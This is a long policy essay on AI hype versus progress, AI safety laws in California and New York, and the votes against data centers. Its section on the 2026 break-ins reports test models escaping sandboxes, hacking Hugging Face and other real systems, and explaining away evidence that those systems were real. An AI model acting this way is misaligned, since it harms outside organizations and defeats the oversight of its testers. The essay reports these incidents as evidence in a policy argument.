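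Two months before the proof, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in the MIT Technology Review essay *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They may have been right about those results, but anyone who concluded that AI was unlikely to produce important new mathematics soon had been shown to be wrong by November.

### Work that a computer cannot grade

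Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In an early test in February, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI parts of his job, and it failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were averaging 65% on a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects.

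In November, Epoch tested six models and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

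A model can score 82% and still fail every task, because a report that gets most things right but misses the main finding is not ready to publish, though an employer could still use it as a draft. This result supports skeptics who say AI cannot yet replace a good researcher, but it does not support those who say AI is useless to good researchers.

METR found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, whom Riley listed among the skeptics of AI doom, said this did not surprise him. Current training works best where a computer can check the answer, so it makes sense that models would lag where success is hard to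 define.

### From more code to more profit

Scherer relies partly on a METR trial from early 2025 as evidence that AI does not raise productivity. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterward believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

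Random assignment made this trial stronger evidence than any survey. The programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to distrust workers' estimates of how much AI helps them. But the trial tested tools that are now well over a year old, and its participants already knew their code unusually well. It could not show how much AI was helping programmers by 2026, when Scherer cited it.

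METR was already running a longer replication, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. METR thought both estimates probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI.

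Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The order gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, so their actual output may not have doubled. Scherer suggests that companies may see no return on AI because low-quality "work slop" frequently slows workers down. The steady reversal rate is some evidence against that explanation, at least at this company.

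Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and faster coding does little to speed up these tasks.

The gains are even harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than the year before. Scherer's claim that the vast majority of companies see no return on AI is somewhat too strong, but he is right that most have gained little from it so far. Hong, Burnham and Bye think AI has advanced quickly, but they also say its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

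### The missing white-collar jobs

Scherer considers fears of mass job losses speculative. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

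Given the timing, AI is unlikely to have caused the whole decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and models that can do long software tasks were years away. High interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could explain much of the early decline. AI may have contributed to the later decline.

The figures do not settle the dispute between Scherer and Sanders. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is large enough to hurt many graduates, but it is less than 2% of the 97 million job losses that Sanders's staff said were possible within ten years. Counting layoffs is a poor way to look for AI's effects because it can miss a shortfall like this. A company can stop hiring junior staff without announcing it, and the people it would have hired do not know that they lost a job.

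### What a crash would show

Scherer expected the largest technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. They are on course to spend more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts this year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, which adds up to as much as $740 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in.

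AI companies' revenue is much smaller than spending on infrastructure but has grown quickly. OpenAI said its annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. The two figures add up to about a twelfth of what the technology giants spent on infrastructure in 2025, although those companies also serve other customers and data centers earn money for years. Anthropic has since gone public in what MIT Technology Review called a blockbuster offering, according to Newsroom America.

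The bubble that N+1 said would burst has kept growing. It could still burst, and Marcus could still be right that the economics "will likely never make sense."

However, a crash would not show that the technology is weak. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data center and must repay it from profits within four years. It earns $0.5 billion in the first year, and its profits double every year after that. By the end of the fourth year it has earned $7.5 billion, so it defaults, even though its customers like the product and it would have earned $8 billion in the fifth year. Competition can also cause defaults by pushing prices down, so that customers get the benefits and lenders get little. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies went bankrupt while the number of people using the internet kept rising.

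### Forecasts that came too early

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters worried about losing control of AI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over its own development. The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the summer of 2025. In August, someone replying to tdo's post pointed out that the best score was 75%. Naam finds a far larger error in the scenario's time horizons, which he says are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measure in their own work. But Mowshowitz reads METR's study of Anthropic as putting the speed of AI research several months ahead of the scenario.

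Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Opus 4.6 passed eight about six months later. Greenblatt had treated very fast progress as plausible but not certain, and he reported the miss himself.

AI companies have also predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic, but in February 2026 Alphabet said that AI was writing about half of its code.

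Some forecasters have also underestimated progress, or thought they had. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was much too low. The latest figure, 27 hours, is close to her original guess, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* scenario were right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed, while N+1 was wrong about the direction. The difference matters for planning because a government that prepares too early loses some money and attention, but one that expects a stall may not prepare at all. But ten predictions are too few to rank the two sides as forecasters.

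| Prediction | Date | Result by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models have reached diminishing returns (Marcus) | November 2024 | Larger models trained on more text brought smaller gains, but other training brought large ones | Right about one method, wrong overall |
| Improvement will stall (N+1) | September 2025 | Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months | Wrong so far |
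| Nobody can work out AI's errors over time (Scherer) | 2026 | Failure rates have fallen sharply on checkable tasks, less clearly elsewhere | Wrong if it means errors cannot fall |
| AI is not making workers more productive (Scherer) | 2026 | Programmers produce more, but most companies report no effect on profit | Too strong for programmers, fair for profits |
| The bubble will burst (N+1) | September 2025 | Investment has grown | Open |
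| AI's economics will likely never make sense (Marcus) | November 2024 | Revenue is growing fast but is far below spending | Open |
| 85% on SWE-bench by summer 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 75% in August 2025 | Too early |
| An eight-hour horizon is plausible by August 2025 (Greenblatt) | Early 2025 | A little over two hours then, about 12 in February 2026 | Too early by about six months |
| AI will write 90% of code within six months (Amodei) | March 2025 | About half at Alphabet in February 2026 | Too early |
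| A 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks | About right |

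## Whether dismissing AI as hype leaves society unprepared

Kagan-Kans's most serious charge against left-wing skeptics concerns preparation. If AI is fake, he writes in Transformer, "nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth that it is real". He does not explain how essays in small magazines would leave a whole country exposed, but his argument needs something like this chain:

1. Left-leaning critics dismiss what AI can do.
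2. Their readers and political allies therefore do not ask for safeguards.
3. Because too few people ask, governments and companies do not adopt them.
4. When AI does something dangerous, the harm is worse than it would have been.

If any link fails, the critics are not to blame for the harm. The first link holds for some magazines and academics, but not for most unions or politicians. The fourth is easier to examine now because AI systems did something dangerous in 2026.

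### The break-ins of 2026

In July two models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In September, Anthropic published a detailed account of four incidents in which versions of Claude gained access to other organizations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that everything around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real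 and had recklessly kept pursuing their task. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goals beyond the exercise.

These incidents count against the view that AI is too weak to need safeguards, since a weak system could not have broken in. But they also fit part of the skeptics' description, because the models were badly wrong about where they were. The models were dangerous because they were both skilled and unreliable, and a critic who looks only at the unreliability will underestimate the danger.

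The fourth link holds at least for technical safeguards inside companies, because better ones would have helped. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but testers turn such filters off to measure what a model can do. Anthropic saw no sign of behavior this severe in its checks before release, and it did not discover an incident from January until August.

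However, dismissal of AI cannot explain the missing safeguards, because the companies that lacked them expect AI to become extremely powerful. Government testers had a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test and then reported that the model had taken unauthorized actions online. Taking AI seriously did not prepare these organizations well enough. A law might still have made them more careful, and two states had tried to write one.

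### Who asked for safeguards

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it that September. He agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted any rules to rest on empirical evidence and to change with the technology (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

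Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and publish a report on each new model summarizing their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees responsible for safety who report serious risks.

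Several left-leaning organizations supported this bill, which would not be expected if left-wing skepticism suppressed demand for safeguards. The supporters listed in the Senate analysis include the California Democratic Party, the state's AFL-CIO federation, the service workers' union SEIU, the progressive network Indivisible, and TechEquity Action, the sister organization of Bracy's group. The list also includes AI safety organizations such as the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project. The eight listed opponents are all business groups. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that both sponsors were Democrats and that the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8.

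The same happened in New York, where two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators received 79 letters about it, 73 of them in favor, and polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press.

Kagan-Kans could reply that he was writing about intellectuals, and that he himself had praised Bores. But then the second link needs evidence that the intellectuals discouraged somebody, and these two bills do not provide it. A lack of public demand also cannot explain what happened to the bills next.

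### Who weakened them

An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, legislators

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
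- kept companies' assessments of the risks of their own internal AI use out of public view.

The public cannot see exactly who asked for each change, because California exempts lawmakers' correspondence from its public-records rules. The committee's phrase still clearly refers to industry, since the bill's recorded opponents were business groups. The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, also spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

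In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did much of the weakening herself. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she crossed out the text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with language almost identical to California's law. People quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said her changes went further than the state's technology lobby had been asking for. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against the bill and Bores's run for Congress. Both supporters and opponents of the bill helped raise money for Hochul's reelection.

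The sponsors still won some concessions. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new state office, funded by developers' fees, will enforce the law. But City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the final deal dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models. It also dropped a rule that would have covered companies based on their computing spending, which matters because some developers of advanced models have little revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the result but did not consider the matter closed.

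The narrower wording had consequences within a year. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials therefore said the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold. Wiener now calls the narrowing a mistake. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, disclosed the hack voluntarily and in August asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

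New York's law could not help either, because a revision had postponed its start from March 2026 to January 2027. Even a strict reporting rule would not have stopped the first break-in, since companies report an incident after it happens, but it could have helped officials and other companies prevent the next one.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. The law is supposed to ease this problem by collecting evidence. A rule that covers most incidents only after somebody is hurt collects much less evidence, so the amendments undermined the law's main purpose as well as weakening its penalties.

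For these two bills, industry lobbying and governors did far more than skeptics to delay safeguards. Some Democrats share the blame, including both governors and eight members of Congress from California who intervened against SB 1047. But they do not seem to have acted out of doubt about AI's power. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praises the industry in its title, and Newsom would have had less reason to protect that industry if he had thought AI was a con.

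The closest thing to a skeptical argument in the record is a complaint by the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that SB 53 would make companies prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". In 2023, critics on the left had made a similar objection to talk of extinction. Their language may have made the trade group's complaint sound more respectable, but there is no sign that it changed any votes, and companies that want fewer rules can call risks hypothetical without the critics' help. Meanwhile, Dayen attacked the "gutting" of the RAISE Act in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine.

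This record covers only modest laws. A person who expects AI to stall can support incident reports but will probably see no need for a treaty on superintelligence. Kagan-Kans's argument that dismissing AI leaves society unprepared is more plausible for measures that make sense only if AI becomes very powerful. He says hardly anyone on the left is thinking usefully about treaties to slow a race to superintelligence, among other subjects.

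### What belief in imminent AGI can cost

People can also prepare badly because they expect too much of AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that those who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow AI down but instead sped it up. In his account, the warnings gave AI companies free publicity from people who seemed independent of them. The companies became rich and powerful on a promise they had not kept, the White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival, and the idea of a race with China took hold.

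Marcus's main example is a dispute at the Pentagon. Anthropic's Dario Amodei resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which accepted a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war and accidentally start or widen conflicts. He also worries that people will ignore warnings about real AGI because earlier warnings came too soon.

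Some of this is persuasive, because a listener can accept the claim that AI will be immensely powerful and ignore the claim that it will be dangerous. This appears to have happened in Washington. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that major figures in the White House, like others in Silicon Valley, dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "doomerism" that will hand the AI race to China. Someone who believes in such a race can argue against almost any safeguard, including state laws like SB 53, on the grounds that it causes delay.

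But Marcus does not show that the warnings caused the race. Governments want technology that might help them in war whether or not anyone has called it an extinction risk, and AI companies had paying customers who cared little about war or extinction. The same warnings also produced demands for restraint, including SB 53, which groups worried about catastrophe sponsored and supported. Marcus's argument has the same weakness as Kagan-Kans's, because both blame writers for decisions made by companies and officials who had strong motives of their own.

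Marcus also assumes that the forecasts of imminent AGI were far too early. Several of the predicted dates proved wrong, but AI's progress since 2025 makes it harder to dismiss the forecasts altogether. Even if Marcus is wrong about the technology, he could still be right about the effect of talking about it, because a correct warning can also set off a race.

Overestimating AI also does damage on a smaller scale. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief, Coyne (2026) warns public agencies against buying AI tools out of fear of being left behind. Software that predicts who will commit a crime, repay a loan or neglect a child has already produced discriminatory and mistaken results. Coyne recommends asking what evidence supports the seller's claims, how much human oversight the tool will need, and whether a simpler change would achieve the same thing. Her examples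 are mostly older prediction systems, so they are weak evidence of what the newest models can do, but her questions are worth asking about any AI tool. If AI disappoints, the investment boom will also have done harm.

### How likely powerful AI has to be

Both mistakes cause harm, so the sensible policy depends partly on how likely powerful AI is. A small calculation with **hypothetical numbers** shows how.

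Suppose that powerful AI arrives with probability p. If it does and society is unprepared, the loss is 100. Preparation costs 5 and halves that loss. Without preparation the expected loss is 100p, and with preparation it is 5 + 50p. Preparation is the better choice when

5 + 50p < 100p

which is true when p is greater than 0.10. Someone who gives powerful AI only a 15% chance, and therefore thinks it will probably not arrive, should still prepare.

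Now suppose that taking powerful AI seriously also leads to wasted investment and unwise deregulation, at a cost of 10 if AI turns out to be weak. This happens with probability 1 − p, so preparation is better when

5 + 50p + 10(1 − p) < 100p

which is true when p is greater than 0.25. The person who gives powerful AI a 15% chance should no longer prepare in this way. Other assumptions move the threshold much further.

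| Assumption | Preparation pays if the chance of powerful AI is above |
|---|---|
| It costs 5 and halves a loss of 100 | 10% |
| Overestimating AI also costs 10 if AI is weak | 25% |
| As in the row above, but a race raises the loss from 100 to 120 before preparation halves it | 30% |
| Overestimating AI costs 10 if AI is weak, and preparation prevents only a tenth of a loss of 100 | 75% |
| It costs 5, halves a loss of 100, and brings benefits worth 5 if AI is weak | 0% |

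The third row is a mild version of Marcus's argument. If the race doubled the loss to 200, preparation that halved it would only bring it back to 100, so preparing would never bring a net benefit. With those numbers, the own goal would be real even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

The threshold also depends on the size of the disaster. Marcus thought a 5% chance was reason enough to prepare. At that probability, preparation that costs 5 and halves the loss is worthwhile only if the loss would be more than 200. Many people who fear extinction would put the loss far higher.

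The extra loss of 10 comes from overestimating AI, and a government can often prepare without incurring it. A law that makes companies report accidents doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is near or give anyone a reason to build more data centers, whereas a crash program to beat China to AGI does both. Skeptics therefore have good reason to support some kinds of preparation and oppose others, and the last row of the table describes the kind they should find easiest to accept.

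### Measures that suit both views

In November 2025 two groups with very different AI forecasts published a joint list of points of agreement. Three contributors had written the *AI 2027* scenario and thought superintelligence might arrive within a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups had met at a workshop to identify their strongest near-term disagreements, and were surprised to find so few.

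Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes where the two groups agree. Both say that nobody has solved how to make AI systems behave as people intend, so society should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They say current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

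Most of these measures would be useful for different reasons in each future, as the following table suggests.

| Measure | Use if AI becomes very powerful | Use if AI stays limited |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Reveal early signs that companies are losing control | Reveal products that fail and hurt people |
| Independent audits | Test for dangerous abilities | Expose claims that a product cannot support |
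| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff warn about hidden risks | Lets staff report fraud or negligence |
| Technical experts in government | Track progress and advise on emergencies | Stop agencies from buying tools that do not work |
| No autonomous control of critical systems | Keeps a capable but misaligned system away from power | Keeps an unreliable system away from decisions it would get wrong |

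The laws in California and New York lack even some of the measures that both groups support. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual change but still want independent audits, which California's legislators removed. Both groups want the public to learn of safety incidents quickly, but SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and requires only an annual summary that omits the companies' names.

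No one who thinks AI is mostly a con signed the agreement, since all its signatories expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which many unions and artists would reject. But Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had asked for transparency and accountability in 2023, so some of the sharpest skeptics agree with the signatories on those measures.

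CFG, a European think tank, used a more systematic method. It imagined five futures, including an arms race between the United States and China, a market controlled by a few firms, and international cooperation. It then selected twenty policies for Europe that performed well in all five. This keeps a government from relying on one forecast, but it can exclude a policy that is badly needed in one future and useless in the others.

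In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, rejects what it takes to be Kapoor and Narayanan's view that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority and need not prepare for dangers that are not immediate enough. Audits and incident reports might reveal that a company was close to building a system nobody could control, but they would not by themselves give a government the power to stop it.

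## When a policy survives the failure of the reasons given for it

A moratorium on new data centers would go further than audits and incident reports, because AI companies need ever more computing power and would eventually run short of it. Its supporters agree on little else. Some live near a proposed site and worry about their water, air and electricity bills. Some think AI is a bubble and want construction to stop before companies lose more borrowed money. Others fear that advanced AI will escape human control and want to slow its development.

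Some of these supporters may be mistaken, but one sound reason is enough to justify a policy. A policy is harder to judge when most of its supporters reject any given reason for it.

### Three reasons and one vote

Suppose three groups of equal size vote on a moratorium. Each group accepts one reason for it and rejects the other two.

| | Data centers harm host towns | AI is a bubble | Advanced AI may escape control | Support a moratorium |
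|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bubble critics | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety advocates | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | Loses 2–1 | Loses 2–1 | Loses 2–1 | Wins 3–0 |

All three groups vote for the moratorium, although a majority rejects each reason for it. If the groups tried to write an official statement of purpose, two of the three would vote down each draft. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature in the same position. All its members want to protect a natural habitat, but a majority rejects each reason proposed for doing so, whether scientific, religious or economic.

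This is one form of the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions produce inconsistent answers. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) takes the standard example from legal scholarship. A court of three judges must hold a defendant liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but not broken. The second thinks the contract was not valid, but that the defendant's conduct would have broken it if it had been. The third thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. Two judges therefore say the contract was valid and two say the defendant broke it, but two also say the defendant is not liable. The paper proves that no voting method that treats all voters and all questions alike can always avoid such inconsistency.

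A group can escape the problem by voting only on the policy, in which case the moratorium passes. It can instead vote on each reason and adopt the policy only if some reason wins, in which case the moratorium fails. A legislature that insists on agreeing on its findings first could therefore reject a policy that every member wants.

Such splits need not be rare. Suppose each voter has a 30% chance of accepting each of three reasons, independently of the others. The chance of rejecting all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about 66% of voters accept at least one reason and support the moratorium. In a large electorate, the moratorium will almost certainly pass even though about 70% of voters reject each reason. List shows that this happens with three reasons whenever the chance of accepting each one is between about 21% and 50%. Splits are less likely among real voters because their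 opinions are not independent. Someone who distrusts AI companies, for example, will tend to accept several complaints about them.

### Whether so much agreement is evidence

A moratorium can win 66% of the vote even if all three reasons for it are false. Suppose voters are fairly good judges, each with a 70% chance of recognizing that any given reason is false. Each voter still has a 66% chance of believing at least one reason and so voting for the moratorium. A large electorate would almost certainly adopt an unjustified moratorium, whereas separate votes on the reasons would almost certainly have rejected all three.

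In other situations, people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what it is. List imagines a committee of scientists who can usually tell whether the planet is warming but not which of several possible causes is responsible. If they voted on the causes one at a time, they would reject each one and wrongly announce that there is no danger. A direct vote on whether the planet is warming would give the right answer.

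Residents may be in a similar position when a developer has told them little about a project. They may see that the terms are bad without knowing whether the water supply, the grid or the town budget will suffer most. Their vote is then some evidence about the deal, but much weaker evidence about the financial health of AI companies or the chance of losing control of AI, because living near a construction site gives them no special insight into either.

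### Agreement for opposite reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin thought that some unanimous support deserves no weight. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people prefer the same option for different reasons. In its example, a poor, traditional country could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect a little extra convenience and think the old way of life will survive. The two groups cannot both get what they expect. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

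The moratorium in the table is spuriously unanimous, since each group denies what the others believe. A more extreme case would pair a safety advocate with an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The advocate is 80% sure that a two-year moratorium would leave AI less advanced in ten years. The investor is 80% sure of the opposite, because he thinks a pause would prevent a crash that would frighten lenders away for a decade. Count the result each person wants as +1 and the opposite result as −1. The advocate's expected value from the moratorium is

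0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

and so is the investor's, although both their beliefs and their wishes are opposed. If new evidence brought both of them to 50%, the value would fall to zero for each. If the evidence settled the question, one of them would change sides. Their alliance lasts only as long as they disagree about the facts.

The neighbors, bubble critics and safety advocates are in a better position, because their three reasons could all be true. Data centers could harm towns, AI companies could be overvalued, and a later generation of AI could still escape control. The main tension is between the bubble critics and the safety advocates, since evidence that AI had stopped improving would help the bubble critics' case and weaken the safety advocates' case.

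Mongin concludes only that spurious support for a policy gives an outside observer no reason to endorse it, not that the policy is wrong. He is criticizing the Pareto principle in economics, which holds that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He treats democratic decisions separately and doubts that spurious unanimity undermines them. A town can therefore legitimately stop a data center for a mixture of reasons. But a senator who wants to extend the ban nationwide cannot cite the town's vote as proof that the ban is wise, and has to say which of the reasons is good.

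### Agreeing on a rule and leaving the theory open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a more favorable view of such agreements. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) argues that diverse societies depend on what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think that humans have obligations to nature, that the species keep ecosystems stable, or that an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

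His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members could not agree on whether punishment should match what an offender deserves or should deter crime. They abandoned the question and based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

Sunstein thinks this approach saves time, lets people respect one another's deepest commitments, and makes defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". But he admits that such agreements can be unjust, and he thinks it is appropriate to challenge commitments that rest on demonstrable factual errors.

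This exception covers much of the argument about data centers. An engineer can measure how much water a data center uses, and an accountant can examine a company's debts, though nobody can measure an obligation to nature. Respect for other people's convictions is a poor reason to leave claims about water use or debt unchecked. Sunstein was also writing mainly about judges, and he says democratic politics has no taboo against arguing over deep principles.

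In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They want researchers who worry about AI's present harms to cooperate with those who worry about its long-term dangers. They recommend such agreements when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their examples include rules for military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on systems that manipulate what people see and believe. A person could support limits on manipulation to protect privacy now, or to stop a future government from using AI to lock in its values indefinitely.

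Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses of such agreements, all of which apply to a moratorium. An agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out what would make it break down. It may be premature, if more discussion would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. And it may be too vague to guide anyone. To avoid vagueness, they advise tying every agreement to a specific action. A ban on data centers above a certain size does this, but a ban that lasts "until safeguards are in place" does not, because neighbors, bubble critics and safety advocates have different safeguards in mind.

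### What voters and legislators have done

Opposition to data centers is now a large political force. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them. On November 3, voters in ten states voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

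Six earlier local votes in 2026 had gone the same way, bringing the year's total to 46 of 47. Giella's report gave that figure for the midterms alone.

The 27 approved measures differ widely:

- 17 full or partial bans, 11 of them in Ohio
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two zoning measures
- two requirements for voters' approval of certain developments
- two nonbinding statements of opposition
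- one requirement for financial guarantees

Several communities set their limits in megawatts. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Grove City, also in Ohio, will require voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

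These thresholds suit people who worry about land, power and water. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees, which could protect it if a company fails. That rule might appeal to critics who think AI is a bubble. None of the measures limits what a company may do with its computers, which is what safety advocates care about most.

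News reports agree that local concerns dominated. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over bills and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. But these reports describe voters' concerns in general terms, and ballots don't record people's reasons for voting as they did.

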